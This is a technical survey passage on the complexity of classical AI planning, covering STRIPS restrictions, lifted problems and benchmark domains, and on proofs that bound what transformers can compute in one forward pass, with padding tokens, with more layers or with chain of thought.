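### How severe a restriction makes planning easy

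To test whether only complicated actions cause the difficulty, Bylander limited the number and kind of preconditions and effects. An effect is a fact that an action adds or deletes, and a precondition here can be negative, meaning that a fact must be false. Negative preconditions make no difference for unrestricted problems. Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian prove in *On the Complexity of Domain-Independent Planning* that one can always replace them by introducing a second fact for the opposite, as the counter does with its bits. For restricted problems, however, negative preconditions can matter a great deal.

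The table combines Bylander's results with one from Erol and colleagues, who proved that finding the shortest plan is NP-complete when all preconditions are positive and no action deletes anything. "Polynomial" means that a polynomial-time algorithm exists.

| Limits on each action | Does a plan exist? | Is there a plan of at most k actions? |
|---|---|---|
| At most two preconditions, both positive, and two effects | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
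| One precondition, any number of effects | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| One effect, any number of preconditions | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| No deletions | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| No deletions, only positive preconditions | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| One effect, only positive preconditions | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| No preconditions | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| One precondition, and a fixed number of goals in the problem | Polynomial | Polynomial |

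To limit each action to two preconditions and two effects, Bylander splits every step of the Turing machine into three actions. The first combines the machine's state, the head position and the symbol into one fact. The second changes the symbol. The third moves the head and sets the new state.

The polynomial cases exclude most problems anyone would want to solve. If actions have no preconditions, for example, nothing requires a robot to pick up a cup before putting it down. Bylander observes that any interesting domain needs actions that have several preconditions and both add and delete facts. Planning is already PSPACE-complete when actions are limited to two preconditions and two effects.

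Bylander's result for actions with a single effect requires an unlimited number of preconditions. Jonsson, Jonsson and Lööw (2013), in *Limitations of Acyclic Causal Graphs for Planning*, reduced the number to two, counting negative ones. Their result also holds for problems whose causal graph has no cycles. This graph has an arrow from each fact that an action depends on to the fact that the action changes, so without cycles, changing one fact never interferes with the facts it depends on. Many researchers had used this property to break problems into simpler parts, but Jonsson and colleagues show that such problems can still force a plan to go through every combination of n true-or-false values, much as the counter does.

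They also found a class of problems in which deciding whether a plan exists takes polynomial time, while deciding whether one exists within a given length is PSPACE-complete. In this class, the arrows again form no cycles, and actions can take every variable from any of its values to any other. For unrestricted STRIPS, by contrast, the two questions are equally hard.

### Problems with short plans

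If no action deletes anything, every fact that becomes true stays true. Every useful action then adds at least one new fact, so a problem with n facts never requires more than n actions. This puts planning without deletions in NP.

Deciding whether a plan exists is simple when all preconditions are positive. The planner applies every possible action until no new facts appear, then checks whether the goal holds. This method can fail with negative preconditions, because adding a fact can permanently rule out another action.

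Bylander uses this effect to encode 3-SAT, the problem of making a logical formula true. Each variable has one action that sets it to "true" and one that sets it to "false", and each can be taken only if the other has not been. Further actions mark a clause as satisfied once one of these choices makes it true. The goal is to mark every clause. For a formula with 1,000 variables and 4,000 clauses, a plan needs at most 5,000 actions, far fewer than the billion in the 30-bit counter. No known algorithm finds such a plan quickly in every case, although the counter's much longer plan is easy to find.

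This encoding also shows that planning remains NP-complete if plans must stay below a fixed polynomial length. If the problem instead gives the limit as a number k, the limit can be exponential, and deciding whether a plan within that limit exists is PSPACE-complete.

Finding the shortest plan is hard even when there are no deletions and every action is always possible. If each action achieves three of the goals, the planner has to cover all the goals with as few actions as it can, which is an NP-complete problem. This matters in practice because many planning programs estimate the distance to the goal by ignoring deletions. According to Betz and Helmert (2009), these programs approximate the distance without deletions because computing it exactly is NP-hard, although it can be done efficiently in some standard domains.

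### Lifted problems

Lifted planning problems, whose actions are written with variables as action schemas, can be much harder than problems that list every action. Their difficulty also depends on whether the schemas are part of the input. Erol and colleagues proved that when they are, deciding whether a plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete. EXPSPACE is the class of problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory.

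A short lifted planning problem can describe an enormous state. With two objects, 0 and 1, a fact with 20 variables has 2²⁰ concrete versions, more than a million, and each additional variable doubles that number. Each version's list of zeros and ones can serve as the address of a cell on a tape, so a short lifted problem can simulate a Turing machine with a million cells.

Plans can be correspondingly long. A lifted problem can describe a binary counter with 2ⁿ bits, and solving it takes at least 2^(2ⁿ) − 1 actions. For n = 10, that is a 309-digit number.

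When the action schemas are fixed in advance and only the objects, initial state and goal vary, the complexity drops back to PSPACE. For example, the Blocksworld action "move x from y to z" has three variables however many blocks there are, so the number of concrete actions grows only polynomially with the number of blocks. A problem with 100 blocks has 990,000 concrete actions and 10,100 facts. A program can therefore write out all the concrete actions and treat the result as an ordinary STRIPS problem. Erol and colleagues also proved that planning is PSPACE-complete for some fixed sets of schemas.

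A general planner has to accept schemas it has never seen, so the EXPSPACE result applies if it takes lifted problems as input. This strengthens the second premise of the argument against transformers. The kind of diagonal argument that separates L from PSPACE also separates PSPACE from EXPSPACE, so no method with polynomial memory, and hence none with polynomial running time, can decide plan existence for all lifted problems. Unlike the corresponding claim about running time for ordinary STRIPS, this conclusion does not depend on the conjecture that P ≠ PSPACE.

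Limiting the length of the plan makes lifted planning easier. Erol and colleagues show that deciding whether a plan of at most k actions exists is complete for NEXPTIME, the version of NP with exponential instead of polynomial time. NEXPTIME lies inside EXPSPACE, the class for the problem without a length limit. Because k is part of the input, it can be at most exponential in the input's size, which rules out the longest plans. In ordinary STRIPS, the unlimited problem reduces to the limited one by setting k high enough to allow every plan. That reduction fails for lifted planning because such a k would have exponentially many digits.

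### Individual domains

Most planning programs work on particular domains, each with a fixed set of schemas, and some domains are much harder than others. Much of what is known about them comes from Malte Helmert, who analysed the domains of the first International Planning Competitions, where researchers compare their planning programs. The following table gives examples from his papers *On the Complexity of Planning in Transportation Domains* (2001) and *New Complexity Results for Classical Planning Benchmarks* (2006), together with Blocksworld and Sokoban.

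| Domain | Task | Finding any plan | Finding a shortest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSR | Restore power after faults in a network | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Blocksworld | Stack blocks into given towers | Polynomial | NP-hard |
| Logistics | Deliver packages by truck and plane | Polynomial | NP-hard |
| Mystery | Deliver packages with limited fuel | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| FreeCell | Solve a solitaire card game | NP-hard | NP-hard |
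| Airport | Move aircraft safely along taxiways | PSPACE-hard | PSPACE-hard |
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto storage squares | PSPACE-hard | PSPACE-hard |

Finding a shortest plan in Blocksworld is hard because of what Gupta and Nau (1992) call deadlocks in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*. Suppose A is on B and C is on D, and the goal is to have A on D and C on B. Neither A nor C can move straight to its final place because the other is in the way, so one must go on the table first. In larger problems many deadlocks overlap, and the planner has to find the smallest set of blocks to put on the table that resolves them all. *Complexity Results for Blocks-World Planning* (Gupta and Nau, 1991) shows that this problem remains NP-hard even when the goal specifies every block's position. The three-block puzzle from the beginning, called the Sussman anomaly in textbooks, became famous because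 the two halves of its goal interfere with each other. Gupta and Nau showed that the right algorithm handles this kind of interaction easily.

In one of Bylander's versions of Blocksworld, a block can move only to or from the table, never directly from one stack to another. Erol and colleagues show that this small change to the rules makes a shortest plan easy to compute, because each block needs zero, one or two moves, and comparing its position with the goal is enough to determine how many.

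Logistics resembles Blocksworld in this respect. Delivering the packages one at a time works whenever a solution exists, so finding some plan takes polynomial time. But a single vehicle that has to take one package from town A to town B and another from B to A must visit one of the towns twice. With many towns and packages, these delivery cycles overlap, and Helmert proved that choosing the fewest towns to revisit is NP-hard, even with one vehicle that can carry everything and drive directly between any two towns. In Mystery, each location has a limited supply of fuel, so a vehicle may be unable to return to a location. Finding any plan can then require finding a route that visits every location exactly once, which is an NP-complete problem.

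Planners often need only a reasonably short plan, so Helmert (2006), in *Solving Planning Tasks in Theory and Practice*, examined how close to the shortest plan a polynomial-time algorithm can get. For Blocksworld and Logistics, such algorithms can guarantee plans within a constant factor of the shortest length. In Blocksworld, unstacking the blocks and rebuilding achieves a factor of two, provided correctly placed blocks are left alone. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the shortest plan in these two domains, and none can guarantee any constant factor in Driverlog, a delivery domain in which trucks need drivers who walk between them.

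*Sokoban is PSPACE-complete* (Culberson, 1997) proves the result in its title by building a Turing machine out of corridors and boxes. The player can push one box at a time but never pull, so a careless push can leave a box stuck for good. Culberson arranges boxes so that they act as doors. Each tape cell has one door for each possible symbol, and only the door for the current symbol is open. The player has to go through that door, which closes it and determines the route to follow. Along the route, the player opens the door for the new symbol and then moves to the neighbouring cell. One other box is out of place in a corridor that the player can reach only if the machine accepts. The number of pushes in the solution is roughly proportional to the machine's running time, which can be exponential in the size of the level. Culberson notes that these levels look very different from popular ones,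 because no box ever moves more than a push or two from its storage square.

The Airport domain is closer to a real application, and some of its competition problems use data from Munich Airport. Aircraft must keep a safe distance on the taxiways, so one may have to move aside to let another pass. Helmert showed that some Airport problems require exponentially many moves. The domain is PSPACE-complete even when at most one action is possible at any time, as in the problems used to prove Bylander's theorem.

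A hard domain can still have easy test problems. In Promela, another competition domain, a planner must find a deadlock in a system of communicating programs, which is PSPACE-complete in general. The 2004 competition used two families of Promela problems, one of which models philosophers around a table who each need two forks to eat. The shortest solution is always to let every philosopher pick up one fork and wait for the other, so a planner that recognises this pattern can solve the problem for any number of philosophers.

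## Proofs about one forward pass

To prove that no transformer can decide in one forward pass whether a plan exists, theorists need an upper limit on what a pass can compute. They get this limit by translating the transformer into a TC0 circuit, which means a forward pass cannot solve any problem that TC0 circuits cannot solve.

### From layers to gates

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, gave the version of this translation that later work builds on. They assume log precision, so for a prompt of n tokens the vector at each position has at most c log n bits, where c is a constant. A vector of this size can store the number of its own position and those of a few others, but not the whole prompt.

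A circuit can compute any function of so few bits by looking up the answer in a table. Only n^c inputs are possible, so the circuit can have one AND gate for each input and one OR gate for each bit of the answer. NOT gates add a third level. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens and vectors of 20 bits, the table has about a million rows, which is large but polynomial in n. Tables like this compute the attention scores, the division that turns scores into weights, and the small network at the end of each layer. Since a table can represent any such function, the proof does not depend on how a particular model computes its scores.

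A table for the averaging step would need exponentially many rows, because the average at one position depends on up to n vectors. The circuit has to add the numbers instead, which requires gates that can count. Majority gates can be adapted to output 1 when at least k of their inputs are 1. With one such gate for every k from 1 to n, the circuit can determine exactly how many inputs are 1, and it can use counts like this to add n numbers at a fixed depth. This is impossible without majority gates. AC0 is the class of problems solvable by circuits like those of TC0 but with only AND, OR and NOT gates. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 1984 proof that such circuits cannot even determine whether most of their inputs are 1.

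Translating one layer into a circuit takes three levels for the scores, one addition for their total, three levels for dividing and multiplying, another addition for the weighted average, and three levels for the small network. If an addition takes s levels, a transformer with d layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2s)d, where the extra three levels turn tokens into vectors. A longer prompt makes the circuit wider but not deeper. If s were 5, for example, a 32-layer model would have 611 levels at any prompt length.

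Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to parallelism. A transformer processes all positions at once, which makes training on enormous amounts of text practical but also makes the computation shallow. They speculate that any equally parallel architecture will have similar limits.

### How precision and attention change the limit

Earlier proofs made less realistic assumptions. In 2020 Michael Hahn proved that transformers with hard attention, in which each position attends only to the highest-scoring position, cannot tell whether a string contains an even number of 1s or whether its brackets match. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, note that these limits seem to apply only to unrealistically long inputs, and that other researchers have found transformers that do both tasks reliably in practice.

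Two years later, Hao, Angluin and Frank proved that transformers with hard attention can solve only problems in AC0. Taking a majority vote is not in AC0, but Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, found that small transformers learn to do it, even on inputs longer than those in training. Real models use softmax attention, which gives every position some weight and can therefore average over the whole input. Average-hard attention, a more realistic version of hard attention, divides the weight equally among all positions that share the highest score. In 2022, Merrill, Sabharwal and Noah Smith proved that transformers with average-hard attention can solve only problems in TC0, and *The Parallelism Tradeoff* extended the result to softmax.

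*The Parallelism Tradeoff* also made the bound uniform by showing that a program with logarithmic memory can write out the circuit for any input length. Strobl's *Average-Hard Attention Transformers are Constant-Depth Uniform Threshold Circuits* (2023) did the same for average-hard attention. Merrill and Sabharwal's *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) tightened the condition further, requiring that a program can answer any question about the circuit in logarithmic time. According to the survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023), their proof provides subroutines that identify the type of node at a given place in the transformer's computation and determine which nodes are connected.

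The stricter condition turns at least one conditional result into a proven one. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* includes computing the permanent of a matrix among the problems that transformers can't solve in one forward pass. The permanent is a sum with one term for every way of picking one entry from each row and column. The impossibility result depends on a conjecture for circuits that take logarithmic memory to generate, but Eric Allender proved it in 1999 for circuits that take only logarithmic time.

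All of these softmax results assumed that numbers have about log n bits, which left open whether transformers with far more precise numbers are also limited to TC0. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) largely settled this by proving that softmax transformers stay in TC0 even if their numbers have polynomially many bits, and that average-hard transformers stay there with exact arithmetic, at least if they have rational weights and no layer normalisation (a rescaling step that most real models use).

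| Attention | Bits per number | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, one position only | Any number | AC0 |
| Average-hard or softmax | Constant | AC0 |
| Average-hard or softmax | Proportional to log n | TC0 |
| Softmax | Polynomial in n | TC0 |
| Average-hard | Exact fractions | TC0 |

Real models use a constant number of bits, often 16, so in theory they belong in the second row. When attention spreads evenly over n tokens, each weight is 1/n, which rounds to zero at constant precision once n is large enough. Log precision therefore assumes more than real hardware provides, so an impossibility proof that allows for it also covers real hardware. The difference between constant and log precision is small at practical lengths, since 20 bits are enough to number a million positions.

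### Why no single pass decides plan existence

If a log-precision transformer could decide in one pass whether any given STRIPS problem has a plan, then a program with logarithmic memory could too, because the transformer's computation is in uniform TC0 and therefore in L.

The reduction from Turing machines translates each instance of any problem in PSPACE into a planning problem, and this translation also needs only logarithmic memory. Running the translator and then the planner would solve the original problem. The translated text is too long to store, but the translator can recompute each symbol when the planner needs it. The combined program would still use only logarithmic memory, so every problem in PSPACE would be in L.

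This contradicts the space hierarchy theorem of 1965, which guarantees that programs with sufficiently more memory can solve problems that programs with less cannot. So no such transformer exists, and the proof doesn't depend on a conjecture. Merrill and Sabharwal include "AI planning" in their list of problems that log-precision transformers cannot solve perfectly, citing Bylander. The other entries have footnotes naming a conjecture, but planning does not.

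Peng and colleagues reach L by a shorter route, without circuits. To compute one vector in the first layer, a program loops over the prompt and keeps a running sum, which takes a few counters and one partial result. The second layer uses the first layer's vectors, but storing them all would take too much memory, so the program recomputes each one when needed. Each further layer adds another nested loop. The memory grows only in proportion to the number of layers times log n. The running time is enormous, but the proof limits only memory. For a 32-layer model and a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the innermost loop would run about 1,000³² = 10⁹⁶ times.

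Random sampling does not avoid the result. If the correct answer always had the highest probability, a program could choose the most probable token and get the correct answer from a single pass, which the result rules out.

### Easier problems need conjectures

Proving that a pass cannot solve some problem in P is much harder, because no one has ruled out that TC0 equals P. For easier problems, the known proofs all show that a pass cannot solve the problem unless two complexity classes are equal. In the table below, NL is the version of L for programs that may guess, and NC1 is a class between TC0 and L.

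| Problem | A fixed-depth transformer cannot solve it in one pass if |
|---|---|
| Does this STRIPS problem have a plan? | (proved) |
| What is the output of this circuit? | TC0 ≠ P |
| Can these rules derive this fact? | TC0 ≠ P |
| Does a path of one-way links lead from s to t? | TC0 ≠ NL |
| Does a path of two-way links lead from s to t? | TC0 ≠ L |
| Is this formula of trues and falses true? | TC0 ≠ NC1 |

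Two of these rows are forms of planning. In Bylander's polynomial-time case, no action deletes anything and all preconditions are positive. An action with preconditions a and b that adds c is then the rule "if a and b, then c", so planning is the same as deriving a fact from rules. If someone writes out every state of a planning problem and every move between states, planning becomes the search for a path of one-way links, which Peng and colleagues call derivability. One pass is probably not enough for these easier forms of planning, but this is unproven.

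The last row shows how narrow the gap can be. Chiang explains that a transformer can check whether the brackets in a formula such as "(false and not true) or (not false and true)" are well formed, but it can't work out whether the formula is true unless TC0 = NC1.

### One action per pass

A planner could be given only solvable problems, so that it never has to decide whether a plan exists. It could then produce one action per pass, with the new state in its prompt each time. For the binary counter, this requires far less computation in each pass. In other problems, however, choosing the first action is as hard as deciding whether a plan exists.

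To build such a problem, take a machine that uses polynomial memory and always stops, either accepting or rejecting its input. (A step counter can force any such machine to stop.) Translate it into STRIPS as before, but leave out the fact that the machine is in its starting state, so that it cannot run yet. Then add four actions:

- Action A is possible only at the start. It records a bet that the machine will accept, and it starts the machine.
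- Action B is also possible only at the start. It records a bet that the machine will reject, and it starts the machine.
- "Collect on acceptance" is possible if the machine has accepted and the bet was on acceptance. It achieves the goal.
- "Collect on rejection" is possible if the machine has rejected and the bet was on rejection. It also achieves the goal.

Both A and B delete the fact that makes them possible, and no action restores it, so a plan can use only one of them, and only once. After that, only one action is possible at each step until the machine stops. Since the machine always stops, the problem is always solvable, and the first action must be A if the machine accepts and B if it rejects.

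A transformer that always chose the right first action would decide in one pass whether the machine accepts. If the machine decides a PSPACE-complete problem, this is impossible for the same reason as before, again without relying on any conjecture. The additions only increase the earlier example, a machine with 10 states, 3 symbols and 1,000 cells, from 4,010 facts to 4,014 and from at most 30,000 actions to at most 30,004.

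Later passes do not help, even if there are exponentially many of them and each is easy, because the only real decision in the plan is the first one, between A and B. The result would be different if the planner could undo that choice. It could choose A, let the machine run to the end and, if A turned out to be wrong, return to the start and choose B. The environment would then carry out the computation, with each pass copying one step of it. In Sokoban, trying A first can make the puzzle unsolvable, because some moves cannot be undone.

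The derivation assumes that the action is the first thing the model writes. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their theorem covers the choice of a single next token, but not a decoder that reads its own earlier output. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a model that writes a chain of thought before choosing an action.

### Length, worst cases and separate models

Merrill and Sabharwal stress that the theorem applies only to "large enough" inputs, and that a transformer may easily solve small instances of the same problems. The theorem is also a worst-case result, which means that any transformer must get some planning problems wrong. There must be infinitely many of these errors, because a program could correct a finite number with a list of exceptions. But they could be extremely rare, and in the betting problem a coin toss is right half the time.

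The proof gives a specific failure for every transformer, though not a practical one. The diagonal argument constructs a planning problem that encodes a machine. This machine simulates the transformer on that same problem and then does the opposite of the transformer's answer, so its tape has to contain the transformer's weights. For a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights, that takes about 128 billion tape cells, each with at least one fact in the initial state. The model may well fail on much shorter problems, but the theorem does not show how to find them.

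A less obvious assumption is that one model, with one set of weights, handles inputs of every length. If each length had its own unrelated model, the models could have answers built in, as non-uniform circuits can. For example, suppose all Turing machines are numbered, and the problem is to decide, given an input of n ones, whether machine n ever halts. No program answers correctly for every n, but a separate circuit for each length can store the one-bit answer. Non-uniform TC0 therefore contains a problem outside L, and the proof fails because it needs TC0 to lie inside L.

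In practice, developers do build new models for longer inputs. London and Kanade, in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, cite Meta, which doubled the vector size of its largest model between Llama 2 and Llama 3 while extending the context window from 4,096 to 128,000 tokens. As a compromise, they propose letting the weights change with input length, provided that a program with logarithmic memory can compute them. The transformers then stay in uniform TC0, and the proof that they cannot decide plan existence still applies.

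But training takes far more computation than that. If the model for each length can be produced in polynomial time, then producing and running it also takes polynomial time in total, so the family cannot be a general planner unless P = PSPACE. The conclusion again depends on a conjecture. If there is no limit on how the weights are produced, nobody has proved that a family of polynomial-size models must fail.

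Extra text in the prompt can have a similar effect. Merrill and Sabharwal construct a transformer with 2d layers that takes a description of any threshold circuit of depth d and an input, and computes the circuit's output. Someone who supplied the right circuit for each input length could make this one transformer solve any problem in non-uniform TC0, including undecidable ones. The impossibility proof therefore assumes that the prompt contains only the planning problem. Even if the prompt could include a circuit, someone would have to find it, and nobody knows whether planning has a threshold circuit of constant depth and polynomial size.

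### More layers

A transformer can solve more problems if its number of layers grows slightly with the length of the input. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove that a transformer that repeats a block of layers about log n times, where n is the input length, can determine whether a path leads from one node of a graph to another. A transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot do this if TC0 ≠ L.

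The construction first records which pairs of points have a direct link. In each later round, it records one point as connected to another if the first connects to some halfway point that connects to the second. Each round doubles the length of the paths covered, so a network of 128 points takes seven rounds. Savitch's method for planning in polynomial memory also looks for halfway states, but it tries them one at a time to save memory, while the transformer tries them all at once. The transformer therefore needs one blank token for every combination of start, halfway point and end.

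Each round takes two layers, and 18 more layers prepare the input and read off the answer. A model with a fixed number of layers can therefore handle networks up to a certain size. With 32 layers it can handle 128 points, and with 80 layers about 2.1 billion, which Merrill and Sabharwal call practically unbounded. These figures are less impressive because the model also needs many blank tokens, about 2.1 million for 128 points and about 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion.

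Blocksworld with ten blocks has about 59 million arrangements. Covering the network they form would take 26 rounds of doubling, so 70 layers would be enough to determine which arrangements can be reached from which, but the construction would also need about 2 × 10²³ blank tokens. A problem with n facts needs at most n rounds of doubling, so the depth grows only in proportion to the number of facts, while the number of blank tokens grows exponentially.

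With polynomial width, logarithmic depth is not enough for a general planner. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that if the number of rounds grows as a fixed power of log n, transformers with blank tokens solve exactly the problems that threshold circuits of the same depth can solve. A program can evaluate such circuits with memory that is also a fixed power of log n. By the space hierarchy theorem, that is too little memory to solve every problem in PSPACE, so these deeper transformers cannot decide plan existence. This result is also unconditional. The argument needs to assume P ≠ PSPACE only when the number of rounds grows much faster, for example in proportion to n.

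*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) compares transformers to a group of computers that each hold a small part of the input and exchange messages in rounds. Finding paths in this setting may require at least about log n rounds. All known methods for finding connections in sparse networks appear to need about that many, and many researchers derive other limits from the conjecture that no faster method exists.

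### Blank tokens

Adding blank tokens, also called padding or pause tokens, gives a transformer more positions to work with but no more layers. Unlike chain-of-thought tokens, the blanks are known in advance, so the model processes them in parallel with the rest of the prompt.

The extra positions matter because a prompt of n tokens allows only about n² comparisons per layer, while a TC0 circuit may have n³ or n¹⁰ gates. London and Kanade use one blank token for each gate and each wire of a circuit. One layer copies each gate's value to its outgoing wires, and the next combines the values on each gate's incoming wires, so two transformer layers reproduce one level of the circuit. With polynomially many blanks and log precision, transformers can therefore solve every problem in TC0, which is also the upper limit from the circuit proof. With constant precision, they can solve exactly the problems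 in AC0.

*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* shows that this result hardly depends on the details of the model. Given enough blanks and at least log precision, the result holds for both softmax and average-hard attention, and adding width or precision within polynomial limits doesn't change it. Only more depth can take such a transformer beyond TC0. Pause tokens may help with problems that split into many independent parts, but they don't bring transformers closer to general planning.

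Without blank tokens, TC0 is only an upper limit. Altabaa and colleagues warn against predicting that transformers will succeed at a task because it is in TC0, since that only means this proof does not rule the task out. They tested seven theories of what transformers can do against the behaviour of trained models, and found that predictions of failure were much more accurate than predictions of success.

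### Composing functions

The separation from PSPACE is about problems that are hard for every computer. Communication complexity gives unconditional limits for tasks that an ordinary program finishes almost instantly. It counts only how many bits have to move from one part of the input to another, regardless of how hard the computation is.

Peng and colleagues apply it to function composition. A prompt lists the mother of each of n people, then the profession of each mother, and finally asks for the profession of John's mother. They prove that a single attention layer cannot answer all such questions if

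n log n > H(d + 1)p

where H is the number of attention averages computed in parallel, d is the number of values in each and p is the number of bits per value.

In the proof, three people each hold part of the prompt. Grace has the list of mothers, Faye has the list of professions and Xavier has the question. The layer's output at the question is a set of weighted averages. To compute them, Xavier needs only H(d + 1)p bits from Faye, which give her part of each sum and her part of the total weight. Faye does not know who John's mother is, so her message has to work for every possible mother. With n mothers and n professions, there are nⁿ possible lists of professions, and telling them apart takes n log n bits. If her message is shorter, two different lists produce the same message, and Xavier will answer wrongly for at least one of them when the question is about a mother whose profession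 differs between the lists.

With 32 averages of 128 values each and 16 bits per value, the message has 66,048 bits. The theorem gives no limit for 5,000 people. For 10,000 people, a list takes about 133,000 bits, so the layer must get at least one question in six wrong, on average over random lists. The result is stronger in one respect than the TC0 argument, which gives no failure rate for a transformer.

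The obvious remedy is to add a second layer, so that the first layer can look up John's mother and the second can look up her profession. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not work for more than one layer, and their results for deeper transformers, such as those on derivability and circuit evaluation, depend on conjectures.

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first unconditional limit for decoders with several layers. Their task applies L functions in sequence, each taking the previous result and a further value from the question. The prompt lists the functions in reverse order, so the last one applied comes first. Each position in a decoder receives no information from later positions, so the decoder processes the tokens describing the last function without information about which of its values will matter. A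 decoder with L layers can solve the task only if its size grows as some power of the prompt length, whereas L + 1 layers suffice with a size that grows only as a power of the logarithm of that length.

The proof depends on this one-way reading. An encoder, whose positions can read in both directions, needs only about log L layers for the same task. Proving unconditional limits of this kind for encoders would also establish lower bounds for threshold circuits that theorists have failed to prove for decades.

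Chen and colleagues' limit applies to transformers in which H × d × p is at most n to the power 1/2^(4L). For a two-layer model of the size used above, H × d × p is 65,536, so the condition holds only for prompts of at least 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ tokens. The theorem shows that an extra layer can make a fundamental difference, but it does not predict failure on any prompt that could exist.

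## Proofs about chain of thought

A single forward pass cannot decide plan existence because its depth is fixed. Chain of thought removes this limit on depth. How much a transformer can then compute depends on how many tokens it may write and how many it can still read.

### How written tokens add depth

In a model with 32 layers, a result computed in layer 20 can affect later positions only from layer 21 on, so one pass can perform about 32 steps that each depend on the one before. If the model outputs the result as a token, that token enters the next pass at the first layer, and all 32 layers can build on it. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of the result to zero. If the model generates T tokens, the number of dependent steps can grow in proportion to T.

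A model can follow a chain of a thousand references with only one lookup per pass if it writes down each position it reaches.

The gain from chain of thought comes from the content of the tokens. *Ceiling of a Task* proves this for accuracy as well as for perfect solutions. Replacing the chain with filler or a restatement of the question limits accuracy to the best a transformer can achieve without a chain. No shallow computation can produce, even approximately, a chain that raises accuracy above this ceiling. Longer inputs require longer sequences of tokens that each depend on earlier ones.

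For some tasks, the benefit of chain of thought has been proven without relying on any conjecture. One is applying L functions in sequence. A decoder with L layers can do this in a single pass only if it is very large, but *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) points out that the task becomes exponentially easier once the model can write down the intermediate results.

### Simulating a Turing machine

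Merrill and Sabharwal prove in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that a transformer can carry out t steps of any Turing machine by writing t tokens. Each token records the state the machine enters, the symbol it writes and the direction its head moves in one step. For a machine with one tape, ten states, three symbols and two directions, 60 different tokens are enough.

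The model never writes out the tape, so before each new token it must compute which cell the head is on and what that cell contains. The head's position is the number of moves right minus the number of moves left, which one attention layer can compute from the earlier tokens. Another attention layer finds the head's most recent visit to that cell and retrieves the symbol the machine wrote there. If the head has never visited the cell, the model reads the original symbol from the prompt or treats the cell as blank. A small network then looks up the machine's rule for this state and symbol.

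Here is the start of a run:

| Step | Head is on cell | Symbol written | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | right |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | right |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | left |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | right |

The tokens contain the last two columns and the machine's state, but not the cell number. After three moves to the right and one to the left, the head is on cell 2. It was last there in step 3, when the machine wrote a 0, so the machine now reads a 0.

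Plan checking allows the same shortcut, since whether a fact holds depends only on the last action that changed it. A model that writes a plan one action at a time can therefore work out the current state from the list of actions without writing the state down.

Attention computes averages instead of sums, which complicates the proof. If the Turing machine's head is on cell 2, the model obtains 2/4 after four steps but 2/9 after nine, and it must treat both values as the same cell. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with layer normalisation, the rescaling step in most real models. The vectors (2/4, 1/4, −2/4, −1/4) and (2/9, 1/9, −2/9, −1/9) point in the same direction, so they become identical when rescaled to length 1. The construction assumes average-hard attention, positions that cannot attend to themselves, and a version of layer normalisation that can act on selected parts of a vector.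 Real models usually differ in all three respects.

### Power by number of tokens

Merrill and Sabharwal also prove two upper limits that do not depend on these assumptions. A transformer that reads n tokens and writes t more runs n + t passes, each over at most n + t positions, so an ordinary program can imitate it in roughly n² + t² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. The program can also store only the written tokens and recompute everything else, which takes memory proportional to t + log n.

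A chain of thought whose length is logarithmic in the length of the prompt adds almost nothing to a transformer's power. For a prompt of a million tokens, such a chain might have 20 tokens. If each of them is a 0 or a 1, there are only about a million possible chains. A circuit can check them all at once and pick the one in which every token is what the model would have written. Li and colleagues use this argument to show that such short chains leave the transformer inside TC0, a tighter limit than the bound of L that Merrill and Sabharwal had proved.

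With a number of chain-of-thought tokens linear in the input length, a transformer can solve any problem that a Turing machine solves in linear time. This includes recognising every regular language, meaning any set of strings that a device with a fixed number of internal states can recognise. A transformer cannot recognise all regular languages in a single pass unless TC0 = NC1. With polynomially many tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P.

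Li and colleagues prove a related result for transformers with softmax attention and a constant number of bits per number, but they allow a different model for each input length. Their transformer evaluates a circuit by writing one token per gate. The position encodings, which mark each token's position, also store the circuit's wiring, so each pass can look up which two earlier values to combine. With polynomially many tokens, these transformers solve exactly the problems in P/poly, the class of problems with polynomial-size circuits. As with other non-uniform families, someone must first find the right circuit for each length.

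With unlimited tokens, a single softmax transformer can compute anything a computer can. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves this using counter machines, which have a few whole-number counters that they can raise, lower and compare with zero. Softmax attention is bad at singling out one position in a very long text, but it is good at counting. Each token names the rule the machine applied, and the transformer computes a counter's value from how often each rule appears.

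The chain of thought must be enormous because the model loads an input into the counters by adding filler until the length of the text, written in binary, encodes the input. For a 30-bit string, this takes more than two billion tokens.

| Tokens written | Problems solvable | Attention | Bits per number | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About log n | At most TC0 | Softmax | About log n | Li and colleagues |
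| About n | At least those solvable in linear time, at most those solvable in linear memory | Average-hard for the lower limit | About log n | Merrill and Sabharwal |
| Polynomial | Exactly P | Average-hard for the lower limit | About log n | Merrill and Sabharwal |
| Polynomial, with a separate model for each length | Exactly P/poly | Softmax | Constant | Li and colleagues |
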